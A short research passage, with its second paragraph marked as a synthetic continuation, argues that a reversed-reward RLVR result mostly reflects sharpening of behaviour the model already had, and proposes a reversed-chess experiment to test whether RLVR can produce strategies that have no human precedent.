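The reversed task is much weaker evidence that RLVR can create competence at an unprecedented objective. Its score came from a model of human judgements, not a verifier, and those judgements identified the bad texts very clearly. People have also written plenty of explicit text, and GPT-2 learned from web pages, so the model could probably produce such text from the start. Training would then only have made that text more frequent, which is sharpening. Losing at chess to an opponent who wants to win is similar, since it also takes little new skill.

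Reversing a verifiable reward is often even less informative. In mathematics, it would reward any wrong answer. A better test would use a game that is still hard when the goal is reversed, such as chess, where both players would try to be checkmated. The board, legal moves and verifier would stay the same, but people have written a great deal about ordinary chess and very little about the reversed game. Researchers could train copies of one base model on each version with the same number of attempts, then test them against search programs given equal computing time. Similar performance would be good evidence that RLVR doesn't need human precedent for a strategy. If the model trained on ordinary chess did much better, the researchers would still have to check whether the reversed game is harder to learn, for example by training small networks on both versions from random weights.
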